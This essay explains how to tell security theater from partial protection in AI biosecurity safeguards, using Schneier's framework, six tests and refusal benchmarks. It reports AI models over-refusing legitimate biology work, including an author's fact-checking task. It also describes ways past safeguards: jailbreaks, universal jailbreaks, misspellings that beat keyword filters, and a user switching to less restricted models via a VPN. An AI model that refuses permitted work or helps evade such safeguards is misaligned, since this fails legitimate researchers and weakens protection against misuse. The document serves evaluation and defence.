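# Telling security theater from partial protection in AI biosecurity safeguards

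## What security theater means and what the safeguards are

Companies that build large AI models put controls on them to stop anyone from using them to make a biological weapon. These model-level safeguards act on the AI model or on access to it, whereas older biosecurity measures act on materials, equipment and laboratories. They are meant to limit uplift, which is how much using AI improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using other available resources. The safeguards are hard to design because so much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that people who make vaccines and people who make weapons need many of the same facts.

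People often disagree about how much the same safeguard achieves. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's assessments indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, and a crude block let everyone outside biology use the model weeks or months sooner. An anonymous biologist came close to calling the same policy security theater in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux, describing it as "ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering". The biologist objected that the block caught questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and that nobody had shown with data that current models enable mass murder more than other technologies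 do. The biologist also argued that similar regulation would delay access to such capabilities by less than a year, because Chinese models exist.

### Feeling safe and being safe

The term "security theater" comes from the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who used it in *Beyond Fear* (2003) for measures that give an illusion of security without reducing risk. In the original passage, which Popik's *Security Theater* reproduces, Schneier accepted that a good countermeasure should both be secure and make people feel secure. He objected to countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality".

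Schneier's later definitions of security theater do not quite match. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines it by purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines it by effect, as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. Purpose and effect can differ. A company might install a filter mainly to protect its reputation and still stop some attackers, and a sincere team might build one that stops nobody. Effect is the better basis for a definition because outsiders can measure it, whereas they can only guess at motive. Security theater is therefore a measure that makes people feel safer while doing little or nothing to make them safer. Partial protection is a measure that fails against some attackers but measurably lowers the chance or scale of harm.

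In the 2007 essay, Schneier also defends some theater. He had visited a maternity ward that put radio tags on newborns' ankles, with an alarm at the door. He counted about 233 infant abductions in the United States over 22 years, against roughly 4 million births a year, or one in 375,000. The tags could hardly lower a risk that small, but they were inexpensive and let frightened parents relax when they handed a baby to a nurse. He said much the same of tamper-resistant drug packaging, which a poisoner with a syringe can defeat, and of the National Guard troops who stood in airports with unloaded guns after September 11, 2001. In each case people felt less safe than they were, and the theater brought their sense of safety closer to the reality. He still thought theater was usually a bad trade, since it can make people feel safer than they are and let officials skip the hard work.

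The defense therefore works only if people's fear exceeds the risk, and in AI biosecurity people disagree about whether it does. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. That suggests the fear is exaggerated, but a low historical rate is weaker evidence about a rare event that could kill very many people, and weaker still if the tools available to an attacker are changing. If the public underestimates the risk, a safeguard that reassures people makes them underestimate it more.

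### The airport checkpoint

Airport screening is the standard example of security theater. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons past Transportation Security Administration screeners. The screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, according to officials cited in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). One tester set off the metal detector, but the pat-down that followed missed the fake bomb on his back.

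Auditors without special knowledge or training ran the new tests at eight airports and got consistent results at every one, the department's inspector general testified in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015). The TSA's head had objected in 2013 that the agency's testers were unrealistically good, calling them "super terrorists" who knew every protocol, but that objection did not fit the new tests. When a reporter asked in 2017 whether screeners had failed 80 percent of a later round, a source said this was "in the ballpark", according to an ABC News report relayed in Slashdot's *US Airports Still Fail New Security Tests*.

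Even so, neither Roth nor Schneier wanted to abolish the checkpoint. In *Why are We Spending $7 Billion on TSA?*, Schneier (2015) argued for cutting it back and called a 95 percent failure rate too high, but he would have accepted 20 percent. A traveler caught with a bomb faces arrest, and even a moderate chance of arrest will deter a sane plotter. He also pointed out that the checkpoints had found 2,212 guns in the previous year and that a gun left in a bag by mistake is easier to spot than a hidden one, which means that a failure rate applies only to a particular kind of attacker.

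His tolerance for leaks applies only when people who get caught face consequences. This condition matters for AI because a chatbot user who meets a refusal loses only a few seconds and can reword the question. If each rewording had an independent 20 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten tries would succeed is about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but a filter without account monitoring is a weaker barrier than a checkpoint with the same miss rate.

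### Five safeguards on the model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has listed about twenty measures against biological misuse. Most of those that act on the model or its users fall into five kinds.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Developers collect dangerous requests paired with refusals and train the model to imitate those refusals. In a further round, human raters or a second AI system working from written principles compare alternative answers, and the developer trains the model toward the preferred ones. According to the Forum, this changes the model's surface behavior but leaves the underlying capability in place. A cleverly built prompt, known as a jailbreak, can bring out the dangerous knowledge, and someone who can retrain the model can remove the refusals.

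A classifier is a separate program that screens users' requests or the model's answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic writes rules for what is in and out of scope, prepares training data from them, and trains a smaller AI system on that data. When the classifier flags something on Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which has less biological ability, so the user gets weaker help. The classifier covers harmful content, dual-use content and a safety margin of requests that are very likely innocent. Anthropic narrowed the margin in August 2026 and reported about 85 percent fewer biology-related diversions in its own testing, though virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier. Schneier calls it a passive failure when a security system misses an attack and an active failure when it acts against someone harmless. Active failures are usually far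 more common because attackers are rare. With AI models, an active failure is an over-refusal, in which the system refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a dangerous one. Passive failures can occur when a user splits a project into innocent-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts.

Removing dangerous training data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. Before training, developers run keyword filters and automated classifiers over the text and discard documents such as weaponization procedures. A related technique, unlearning, tries to erase a capability from a finished model, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, modest effort may be enough to reverse it. Filtering is difficult because the facts that would help an attacker also help a vaccine researcher, and a model may infer what is missing from what remains. Unlike most of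 the alternatives, though, filtering still offers protection in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can't control how people run or alter the downloaded model, because its classifiers, identity checks and account bans work only on its own servers. The downloaded model still lacks the filtered knowledge until someone trains it back in.

Verified access screens users rather than questions. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) opens with the problem of whether it is safe to answer a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. The wording alone is not enough to tell. Under the paper's proposal, which it describes as high-level only, verified users could see dual-use outputs and others could not. Anthropic now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives professionals more permissive safeguards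 for biology work. Verification blocks nothing unless the default for everyone else is strict, so its main contribution is to make a strict default tolerable. People with stolen identities can get past it, and it shuts out legitimate users who want to stay anonymous.

Account monitoring looks for patterns over time that single questions may not reveal, and ends in a ban or a restriction. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of worrying pathogen and toxin research. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) recounts one in which a classifier flagged a request to draft a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. After a refusal, the user, who had ties to a military research institute, tried to reach less restricted models through a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. Anthropic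 banned accounts, limited others to older models and shared its findings with governments and other companies. It did not know whether anyone had meant harm. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic acted because of the combination of sensitive work and concealment. The virologist Kristian Andersen told *Science* that many of the experiments, perhaps all, were basic biology, according to Dnews' Greek news report *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. So even in the clearest public case of monitoring, outsiders cannot tell whether it prevented anything.

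### Where each control acts

Broadly, an attacker has to choose a biological agent, acquire it, produce it in quantity and release it. Model-level safeguards are meant to limit the information an attacker can get from an AI model. Other controls apply to physical chokepoints, which are materials, services or machines that an attacker must obtain and that few suppliers control.

| Stage | Model-level safeguards | Physical controls |
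|---|---|---|
| Choosing an agent | Refusal training, classifiers and data removal limit what the model explains | Almost none, since the attacker has bought nothing yet |
| Acquiring it | The same three limit advice; verification decides who gets fuller answers | DNA synthesis screening (checks on orders for made-to-order DNA and on the customers); vetting of staff who handle dangerous pathogens; export controls |
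| Producing it | The same, for laboratory problems; monitoring can connect questions from different weeks | Customer checks by equipment sellers; oversight of "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote clients; export controls |
| Releasing it | Refusal training and classifiers act on requests for help; monitoring may lead to a report to the authorities | Few chokepoints; police work and emergency response remain |

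Physical controls work mainly in the middle two rows, regardless of where the attacker's knowledge came from. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that an AI-generated design is a digital prediction that harms no one until somebody produces it. It also argues that even non-experts can already find the basic information for causing biological harm without AI. A model-level safeguard can therefore remove at most the AI-added risk, which is the risk of a biological attack with unrestricted AI help minus the risk without AI. point.free's *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* argues that the behavior of living material is the greater difficulty, and suggests that software guardrails dominate the debate because they are easy to test and easy for the public to understand.

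### Beatable and useless are different claims

A safeguard is security theater if about as many of the people who might plausibly try would succeed with it in place as without it. A single jailbreak proves that a safeguard can be beaten, meaning that at least one person with one method can get past it, but doesn't show whether the safeguard is theater.

Ordinary door locks offer partial protection. A burglar with picks can open one, but people still lock their doors because most of those who try a handle carry no picks. Vaccines also fail in some recipients, and doctors judge them by comparing illness among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. A single illness in a vaccinated person is very little evidence of whether the vaccine works. When an attack requires several stages, a safeguard that halves the attacker's chance of completing one stage and leaves the others unchanged also halves the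 chance that the whole attack succeeds. This calculation fails if the blocked attacker substitutes equally good help from another model or source.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overrate a safeguard. A classifier might block thousands of requests from curious amateurs who could never have managed the laboratory work, but miss the one trained microbiologist. It would have an excellent block rate and remove almost no risk. The absence of attacks doesn't prove much either. Schneier observed in 2015 that no terrorist had brought down an American plane since 2001, even though screeners had been failing their tests throughout that time. He explained that very few terrorists were trying.

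## Six tests that separate theater from partial protection

To decide whether a safeguard is theater, a reviewer needs to know how much it does and how much people think it does. Six questions cover both:

1. Does the developer name the attacker and the step that the safeguard should block, and say what would count as failure?
2. Does the safeguard stop dangerous requests more often than ordinary ones?
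3. Does it raise the named attacker's cost in time, money, skill or exposure by enough to change what that attacker does?
4. Is equally good help unavailable elsewhere?
5. Do outsiders test the safeguard, and does the developer publish and repair the failures they find?
6. Do public claims stay within the measured effect?

The order of the tests matters because later answers depend on earlier ones. For instance, nobody can judge whether a burden would deter an attacker without first identifying the attacker.

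### Where the tests come from

Four of the tests derive at least partly from two published procedures. The older one is in Schneier's *Beyond Fear*, whose opening chapter, *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, gives five steps for judging any security measure. The first two steps are to identify the assets that need protection and the threats to them, including who might attack and how. Step 3 is to find out how well the measure reduces those risks, step 4 is to look for new risks that it creates, and step 5 is to count its costs and other drawbacks, such as lost convenience and privacy. Only then can the evaluator judge whether the measure is worth having. Step 4 is easy to forget. In one of Schneier's examples, recounted in *Review of Beyond Fear* (2003), the best place to set off a bomb in an airport would be the long line at the security checkpoint.

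The newer procedure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and their safeguards. AISI published it in February 2025 as *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, and it also has five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers and its own assumptions. It describes the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they are good enough, and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan justify claiming that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to. AISI wants third parties to collect or check some of the evidence, and sees value in publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary.

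| Test | Schneier's steps | AISI's principles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Named attacker, step and failure line | Steps 1 and 2 | Principle 1 |
| 2. Dangerous against ordinary requests | Part of step 3 | Part of principle 3 |
| 3. Higher cost for the attacker | Step 3 | Principle 3 |
| 4. No equal help elsewhere | None | None |
| 5. Outside testing and repair | Part of step 3 | Principles 3, 4 and 5 |
| 6. Claims within the measured effect | None | None |

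Tests 4 and 6 are additions. Schneier notes that attackers may get around new security by changing their plans slightly, and he writes at length about the gap between feeling secure and being secure, but he makes neither point into a step. AISI's principles all concern one developer's own system, so they don't cover what an attacker could get from a rival's model or what the public comes to believe.

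### Test 1: a named attacker and a failure line

Nobody can measure how well a safeguard works until the developer says whom it should stop and from doing what. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how specific a developer can be. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and this one concerns an imaginary company that follows AISI's principles. The attacker has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it. The safeguards fail if the expected harm that the AI assistant adds exceeds a threshold the company set beforehand.

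A company without a safety case can start from its usage policy. AISI suggests turning a rule that forbids users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks. If someone then carries out an attack with the model, it counts as a safeguard failure and not only as a violation by the user.

A promise of "robust protections against misuse" fails this test because no result could contradict it. Published safety policies are usually better, though they can still leave gaps. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies, and every policy in its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds, such as a model's potential to help develop biological weapons. These thresholds establish when a company needs safeguards, but not when the safeguards have failed. An earlier Anthropic policy,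 quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), went further. It named "non-state adversaries" as the attackers and called for a compelling case that the company had mapped the routes to catastrophic misuse, but "non-state adversaries" could mean a lone teenager or a wealthy cult with its own laboratory.

A developer can also pass too easily by naming a weak attacker. The argument in Clymer and colleagues' example depends on expert judgment that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route. If the assistant also helps trained microbiologists, the developer could meet its own standard and miss the larger danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that assessing this kind of risk with confidence requires both a sound account of the threat and a robust way to test it, and found that earlier studies were often speculative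 or limited in method. A reviewer should therefore ask why the developer chose this attacker and who else might plausibly attempt an attack.

### Test 2: dangerous requests against ordinary ones

A filter that blocks dangerous and ordinary requests at the same rate isn't detecting danger. If it stops 60 of 100 dangerous requests and 2 of 100 ordinary ones, it passes this test. If it stops 60 and 55, it is probably reacting to something both groups share, such as the name of a virus. Almost any filter can tell virology from cooking, so the ordinary requests should be harmless questions that look like the dangerous ones, such as a vaccine laboratory's questions about the same virus.

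Filters also tend to go wrong on those harmless questions. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes asking AI agents to fact-check his own review of biosecurity research, which covered safeguards and ways of evading DNA screening. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he finished the checking by hand. One person's experience can't establish an error rate, but it suggests that people who study biological defense may be refused more often than a company's average for all users would indicate.

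Even a filter that passes can raise too many false alarms for people to check. *Review of Beyond Fear* gives Schneier's example of a face-recognition system at a football stadium that is 99.9 percent accurate and has photographs of every known terrorist. It would wrongly flag 75 people at each game and find one real terrorist every 133 games. The guards would get about 10,000 false alarms for each correct one (75 × 133) and would soon stop paying attention. Account monitoring can have the same problem when a person reviews the alerts, though an automatic block doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

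A low score on this test doesn't always mean theater. A developer that blocks every biology question scores low because it treats vaccine researchers and attackers alike. The block obstructs legitimate research, but it may still stop the attackers. A low block rate for both groups points to theater, because an attacker who meets an occasional refusal can ask again. The comparison is also unreliable when attackers split up their projects, since there may be no single dangerous request to block.

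### Test 3: a cost that changes what the attacker does

A safeguard can detect danger well and still be easy to bypass. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous data from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but that further training might undo it. The filtering therefore looks good on test 2, but its score on test 3 depends on whether the attacker could retrain a model.

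Clymer and colleagues measure how many hours it takes to get harmful help from a chatbot despite its safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps toward an attack. A red team, people paid to break the safeguards, then tries to get answers. The company grades each answer from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the unprotected model gives, and plots how many requests each tester has had fulfilled against the hours spent. Because banning testers' accounts would interrupt the experiment, the company tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time a real user would need to get a new account, which a separate team has measured. It then compares the total with estimates of how long novices would be willing to keep working.

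The delay a safeguard causes should be compared with the time an attacker has available, because the same delay matters less to someone with more time. Suppose a project needs 40 forbidden answers and each takes two hours of rewording to extract. The safeguard adds 80 hours, which would probably put off someone who had planned to spend two weeks. For someone who has set aside six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, it adds only 8 percent. The safeguard adds even less time if the attacker quickly finds a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model answer any question as if it had no safeguards. If finding one takes six hours, the safeguard adds only those six hours, however many answers the project needs.

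According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI found a way past every system it tested, but the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. A few hours wouldn't deter a patient attacker with the same skills, but a novice might never find the jailbreak. Evidence passes this test if it shows that the named attacker would give up, get caught or fall back on a much worse method, which a count of blocked requests can't show.

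The measured effort needed to break a safeguard can also fall suddenly. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anyone with such a tool needs less skill than the testers whose hours were used in earlier estimates. Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example numbers, risk took three months to cross the threshold, which would leave a company time to repair the safeguard or restrict access. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and it counts only time, so it would not account for an attacker who gives up for fear of arrest.

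### Test 4: no equally good help elsewhere

A blocked attacker may switch to another tool. A reviewer can put the same requests to the best alternatives, such as rival chatbots, open-weight models and web searches, and compare the answers. The safeguard passes if the named attacker would get clearly worse help from these alternatives or would have trouble getting any. It fails if a free model answers just as well. The existence of another source isn't enough to fail the safeguard, because that source may make more mistakes, and a novice may be unable to tell a plausible mistake from a correct protocol.

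A passing result can become outdated as other models improve. In 2026 AISI compared models on cybersecurity tasks and found that two recent open-weight models performed like the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Biology may differ, but if the gap is similar, a safeguard on a leading closed model provides months of delay, and a reviewer should repeat the test at least that often.

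An attacker may also build the substitute. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, argue that AI systems that write software could help people modify or build harmful biological AI tools, and so get around the safeguards on existing ones. AISI has tested whether these systems can re-create published biological tools from limited information. If they can, controlling access to the original tool achieves less.

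When several companies sell equally capable models, each company's safeguard fails this test because an attacker can go to the others, even though the safeguards would work if every company adopted them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Anthropic's earlier policy let the company consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. The policy also required Anthropic, in that case, to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. This reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every company follows it, none will have safeguards. A reviewer can avoid this problem by applying the test twice, first with the other companies as they are and then as if they had all adopted the same safeguard. A safeguard that fails the first time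 and passes the second is a good candidate for a common standard.

### Test 5: outside testing and repair

Companies have reasons to think well of their own safeguards. *All Security Involves Trade-offs* advises evaluators to judge a measure by how it works against real attackers, not by the manufacturer's literature. Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, traces a related rule in cryptography to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Under this rule, only the key to a well-designed system has to stay secret, so everyone can inspect the rest. The rule fits AI safeguards imperfectly because they have no key to change, and a published jailbreak works for everybody until the developer fixes it. It is therefore sensible to report a flaw privately and publish it after it is repaired. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have studied how far cybersecurity disclosure practices can apply to AI safeguards.

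You can tell a lot about a safeguard from the terms on which its testers work. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the company hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them large sums when they succeed and makes sure they own no shares in it. The testers have at least as many resources as the attacker would. The company also pays a bounty to members of the public who report jailbreaks, and it updates the model and its classifiers every day to block the methods it learns about. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the company has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

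A company fails this test if it chooses friendly testers, gives them only a few days and publishes only a favorable summary. Government testing doesn't entirely solve the problem. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so the companies can decide how much testing to allow.

Published failures are easy to misread. A company that reports and repairs forty flaws looks worse than one that reports none, even though the second company may not have looked for any. Repairs can mislead too, because a developer that trains its classifier on the testers' tricks may end up with one that stops only those testers. Clymer and colleagues therefore let their imaginary company learn from the red team only through the routine repairs that any discovered jailbreak would prompt. A safeguard that no outsider has tested fails test 5, but it might still work well. Its effect is unknown,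 so the failure doesn't show that it is theater.

### Test 6: claims within the measured effect

The first five tests concern what a safeguard does, and the last concerns what people hear about it. A company that has measured refusals on 500 test questions can report the refusal rate on those questions. It needs more evidence to say that novices would give up, and still more to say that an attack has become less likely. Turner's review is largely about the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk, and public statements can present the first as if it were the second. Absolute language is a warning sign, and Schneier blames words like "always" and "never" for many bad security decisions.

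A claim such as "in 300 hours of outside testing, no novice got a complete answer to more than two of our 40 test requests" would pass if the records supported it. It states who the attackers were and what was measured, so readers can see that the company hasn't tested experts. The claim "Our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" would fail because the same records wouldn't support it.

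Carefully worded claims can still mislead if the qualifications sit in a technical appendix and the press release leaves them out, so a reviewer should look at what legislators, journalists and customers came away believing. A developer with no safeguards can also pass test 6 by making no public statements, so the test can't identify good protection by itself.

### Effect and reassurance

Theater combines a low effect with high reassurance. Tests 2, 3 and 4 show how large the effect is, and test 6 shows whether the reassurance exceeds it. The grid below gives an invented safeguard for each combination of effect and reassurance.

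| | Low reassurance | High reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| **High effect** | *Quiet protection.* A developer links suspicious questions across accounts and closes those accounts before a novice can finish a project. It mentions the system only in a technical report. | *Protective but oversold.* Identity checks and a classifier make most novices give up. The developer advertises the model as "bioweapon-proof", though a trained virologist with a university account can get full answers. |
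| **Low effect** | *Ineffective but harmless.* A developer tries out a filter that hardly distinguishes dangerous questions from ordinary ones. It publishes the poor result and tells nobody to rely on the filter. | *Security theater.* A chatbot displays a "biosecurity shield" and blocks 200 pathogen names. Misspelling a name gets around it, but the developer assures legislators that the problem is solved. |

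Strong reassurance is fine when a safeguard's effect justifies it. The "bioweapon-proof" model is oversold because its developer claims it stops everyone but has shown only that it stops novices. A critic who sees the virologist succeed may call the checks theater and demand their removal, which would let the novices back in. It would be better to correct the claim and keep the checks. Correcting the claim about the "biosecurity shield" would still leave a keyword filter that protects almost nobody, so the developer would need to replace the filter.

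A safeguard can reduce risk and still not be worth adopting. Suppose a filter halves an AI-added risk of one in 100,000 a year but takes a week of work each year from 1,000 vaccine researchers. It removes a risk of one in 200,000 a year, so it is partial protection by definition. Whether that is worth nearly 20 years of researchers' time depends on how many people an attack would kill and what the research would have achieved. These questions belong to Schneier's fourth and fifth steps, and the six tests don't settle them. The fourth step also covers new risks that a safeguard creates. For example, a company that verifies biologists' identities has to store records that someone might steal.

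The definition of theater rests on effect, so a wish to reassure people doesn't show whether a safeguard is theater. *All Security Involves Trade-offs* observes that well-intentioned people often promote ineffective security, partly because officials need to be seen doing something and partly because they expect too much from technology.

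## Testing which requests a safeguard stops

Researchers use a refusal benchmark to find out whether a safeguard stops dangerous requests more often than legitimate ones. Experts write prompts and label each one as dangerous or legitimate. The researchers send every prompt to a model several times, and a grader, usually another AI model, records whether the model refused or answered each time. This gives a refusal rate for each kind of prompt. The benchmark doesn't test whether an attacker would have given up after a refusal, or whether the withheld answer would have been useful.

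A safeguard can miss a dangerous request or refuse a legitimate one, and an overall refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these errors. In an invented example, two safeguards each receive 1,000 biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused, out of 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Legitimate requests refused, out of 900 | 10 | 90 |
| Overall refusal rate | 10% | 10% |
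| Share of dangerous requests refused, minus share of legitimate ones | 89 points | 0 points |

Safeguard A refuses nine in ten dangerous requests and rarely refuses others. Safeguard B refuses a tenth of each group, so it does no better than refusing requests at random. Statisticians call the number in the last row Youden's J. It is 100 points for a safeguard that refuses every dangerous request and no others, and zero for one that refuses both groups at the same rate.

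The refusal rate on dangerous prompts isn't enough on its own, because a model that refuses everything scores 100 percent. A count of blocked requests from real users is even less informative. Real threats are so rare that, as in Schneier's football stadium example, almost all the blocked requests would be false alarms.

### High refusal rates with little discrimination

Some real models resemble Safeguard B, except that they refuse nearly everything. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target protein. The first version uses an ordinary human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous germ, and the third a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Of the 19 models tested, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate, but it refused 91.5 percent of the harmless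 versions as well as 95.3 percent of the riskiest. xAI's Grok 4.20 ranked seventh in overall refusals but separated the versions best, refusing 81.7 percent of the riskiest and 3.0 percent of the harmless.

Stricter safeguards can also be worse at separating harmless requests from risky ones. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, the refusal rate for the harmless versions rose from 32.9 to 76.6 percent. The rate for the riskiest versions was already 100 percent, so it couldn't rise.

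It isn't clear that a model should refuse all of those riskiest versions, because they keep a legitimate research purpose. One is a request for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could also be a first step in designing an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 more prompts with an openly harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose. All four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 refused these every time. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused once in 75 attempts. The benchmark therefore showed no benefit from Opus 4.7's extra strictness on plainly harmful requests, though 15 prompts are too few to rule out a benefit elsewhere.

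A classifier can also block a dangerous request for a reason unrelated to the danger. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six freely available classifiers on 33 concealed threats and 40 legitimate research tasks. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats (76 percent) but also blocked 55 percent of the legitimate tasks. Its label for weapons of mass destruction came up 34 times on legitimate research and three times on threats. The classifier caught the threats mainly under a label for abuse of code-running tools, apparently because they contained scripts or sequence files. If so, an attacker might get through by presenting the same request differently.

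LatchBio tested these classifiers in isolation, and several of them weren't designed to read biological data, so the results don't describe the layered systems the large developers run.

### BioTIER

The broadest comparison of models comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which released its BioTIER benchmark in July 2026. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts that 15 specialists with PhDs wrote by hand and reviewed in three rounds. The prompts fall into three sets:

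- 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, such as getting around DNA synthesis screening. SecureBio wants models to refuse these to practically everyone.
- 149 prompts on dual-use research methods. SecureBio wants models to refuse these to the general public and answer them for verified scientists.
- 144 prompts that a model should always answer. They range from ordinary biology to questions that touch on a risky subject but ask only for harmless or widely known facts.

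The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times, as a single question without tools or any attempt at persuasion. A reply counted as an answer if it contained the substance of what was requested, even if it was incomplete or came with warnings.

On the first two sets combined, refusal rates ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. No open-weight model reached 50 percent. On the harmless set, most models answered more than 98 percent of the prompts. The exceptions were mainly Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3 percent, so the model that refused dangerous prompts most often also wrongly refused about one harmless prompt in four.

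Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the two models that over-refused most, made most of those wrong refusals on questions close to a dangerous subject and few on general biology. This suggests that they don't simply block anything biological, and that a developer can reduce the errors by adjusting which questions the safeguard blocks, without removing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that improvement is possible. Between May and July 2026, the share of dangerous prompts it refused rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

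Sonnet 4.6 and the July version of Gemini 3.1 Pro both score a little above 70 points on Youden's J. Sonnet missed about 4 percent of the dangerous prompts, while Gemini missed about 27 percent but almost never refused a harmless one. Youden's J treats the two errors as equally bad, so it can't show which model has the better safeguard. Someone who thinks that a missed request could contribute to a catastrophe will prefer Sonnet's errors, and someone who runs a teaching laboratory may prefer Gemini's.

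Two other findings limit what readers can conclude from any single score. Refusal rates changed within weeks, so a published figure needs a date. Gemini improved, while GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent and Grok 4.20 from 80.2 to 68.0 percent. The average also hid a large weakness on one topic, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety. That topic accounted for more than 40 percent of the dangerous prompts that each of the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. An attacker who needed help with that topic would meet almost no resistance from models that refuse about 95 percent of dangerous prompts overall.

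The strictest models also have permissive competitors. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse to answer for the public. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. However, the grading recorded only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct. BioTIER therefore shows that an attacker can easily find a model that will answer, but not whether its help is as good as a stricter model's would be.

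### BioSecBench-Refusal and why its results differ

A second benchmark from July 2026 seems to contradict the first. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that most systems refused routine research more often than hidden threats. The team, from LatchBio and American Wetware, tested AI agents, which can open files, run software and work through a task in many steps. They ran 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it, each three times on every task.

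The 61 routine tasks come from published research. One is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which an antivenom developer might want. The 46 threats are fictional and look innocent. One is a request for help producing a protein described only in an attached file, and the agent has to inspect the file to discover that the protein is a toxin. Depending on the system, agents refused 7 to 74 percent of the routine tasks and 1 to 62 percent of the threats.

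| | BioTIER | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous items | Questions on dangerous topics | Innocent-looking tasks with a hazard concealed in the data |
| Legitimate items | Questions that anyone should be able to ask | Professional tasks, often with alarming words in them |
| Setting | One question, no tools | An agent with files and software |
| Dangerous items refused | 5.6–96.4% | 1–62% |
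| Legitimate items refused | 0–23.7% | 7–74% |

The results are compatible if most safeguards react to wording. Such a safeguard would do well on BioTIER, where the dangerous questions usually sound dangerous, but badly on BioSecBench-Refusal, where the antivenom task contains the word "toxin" and the request to make a toxin doesn't. Two findings by Wintermute and colleagues suggest that safeguards do react to wording. Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more threats, with a correlation of 0.91, and most refusals came from the developer's filter before the model had started work. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4 percent.

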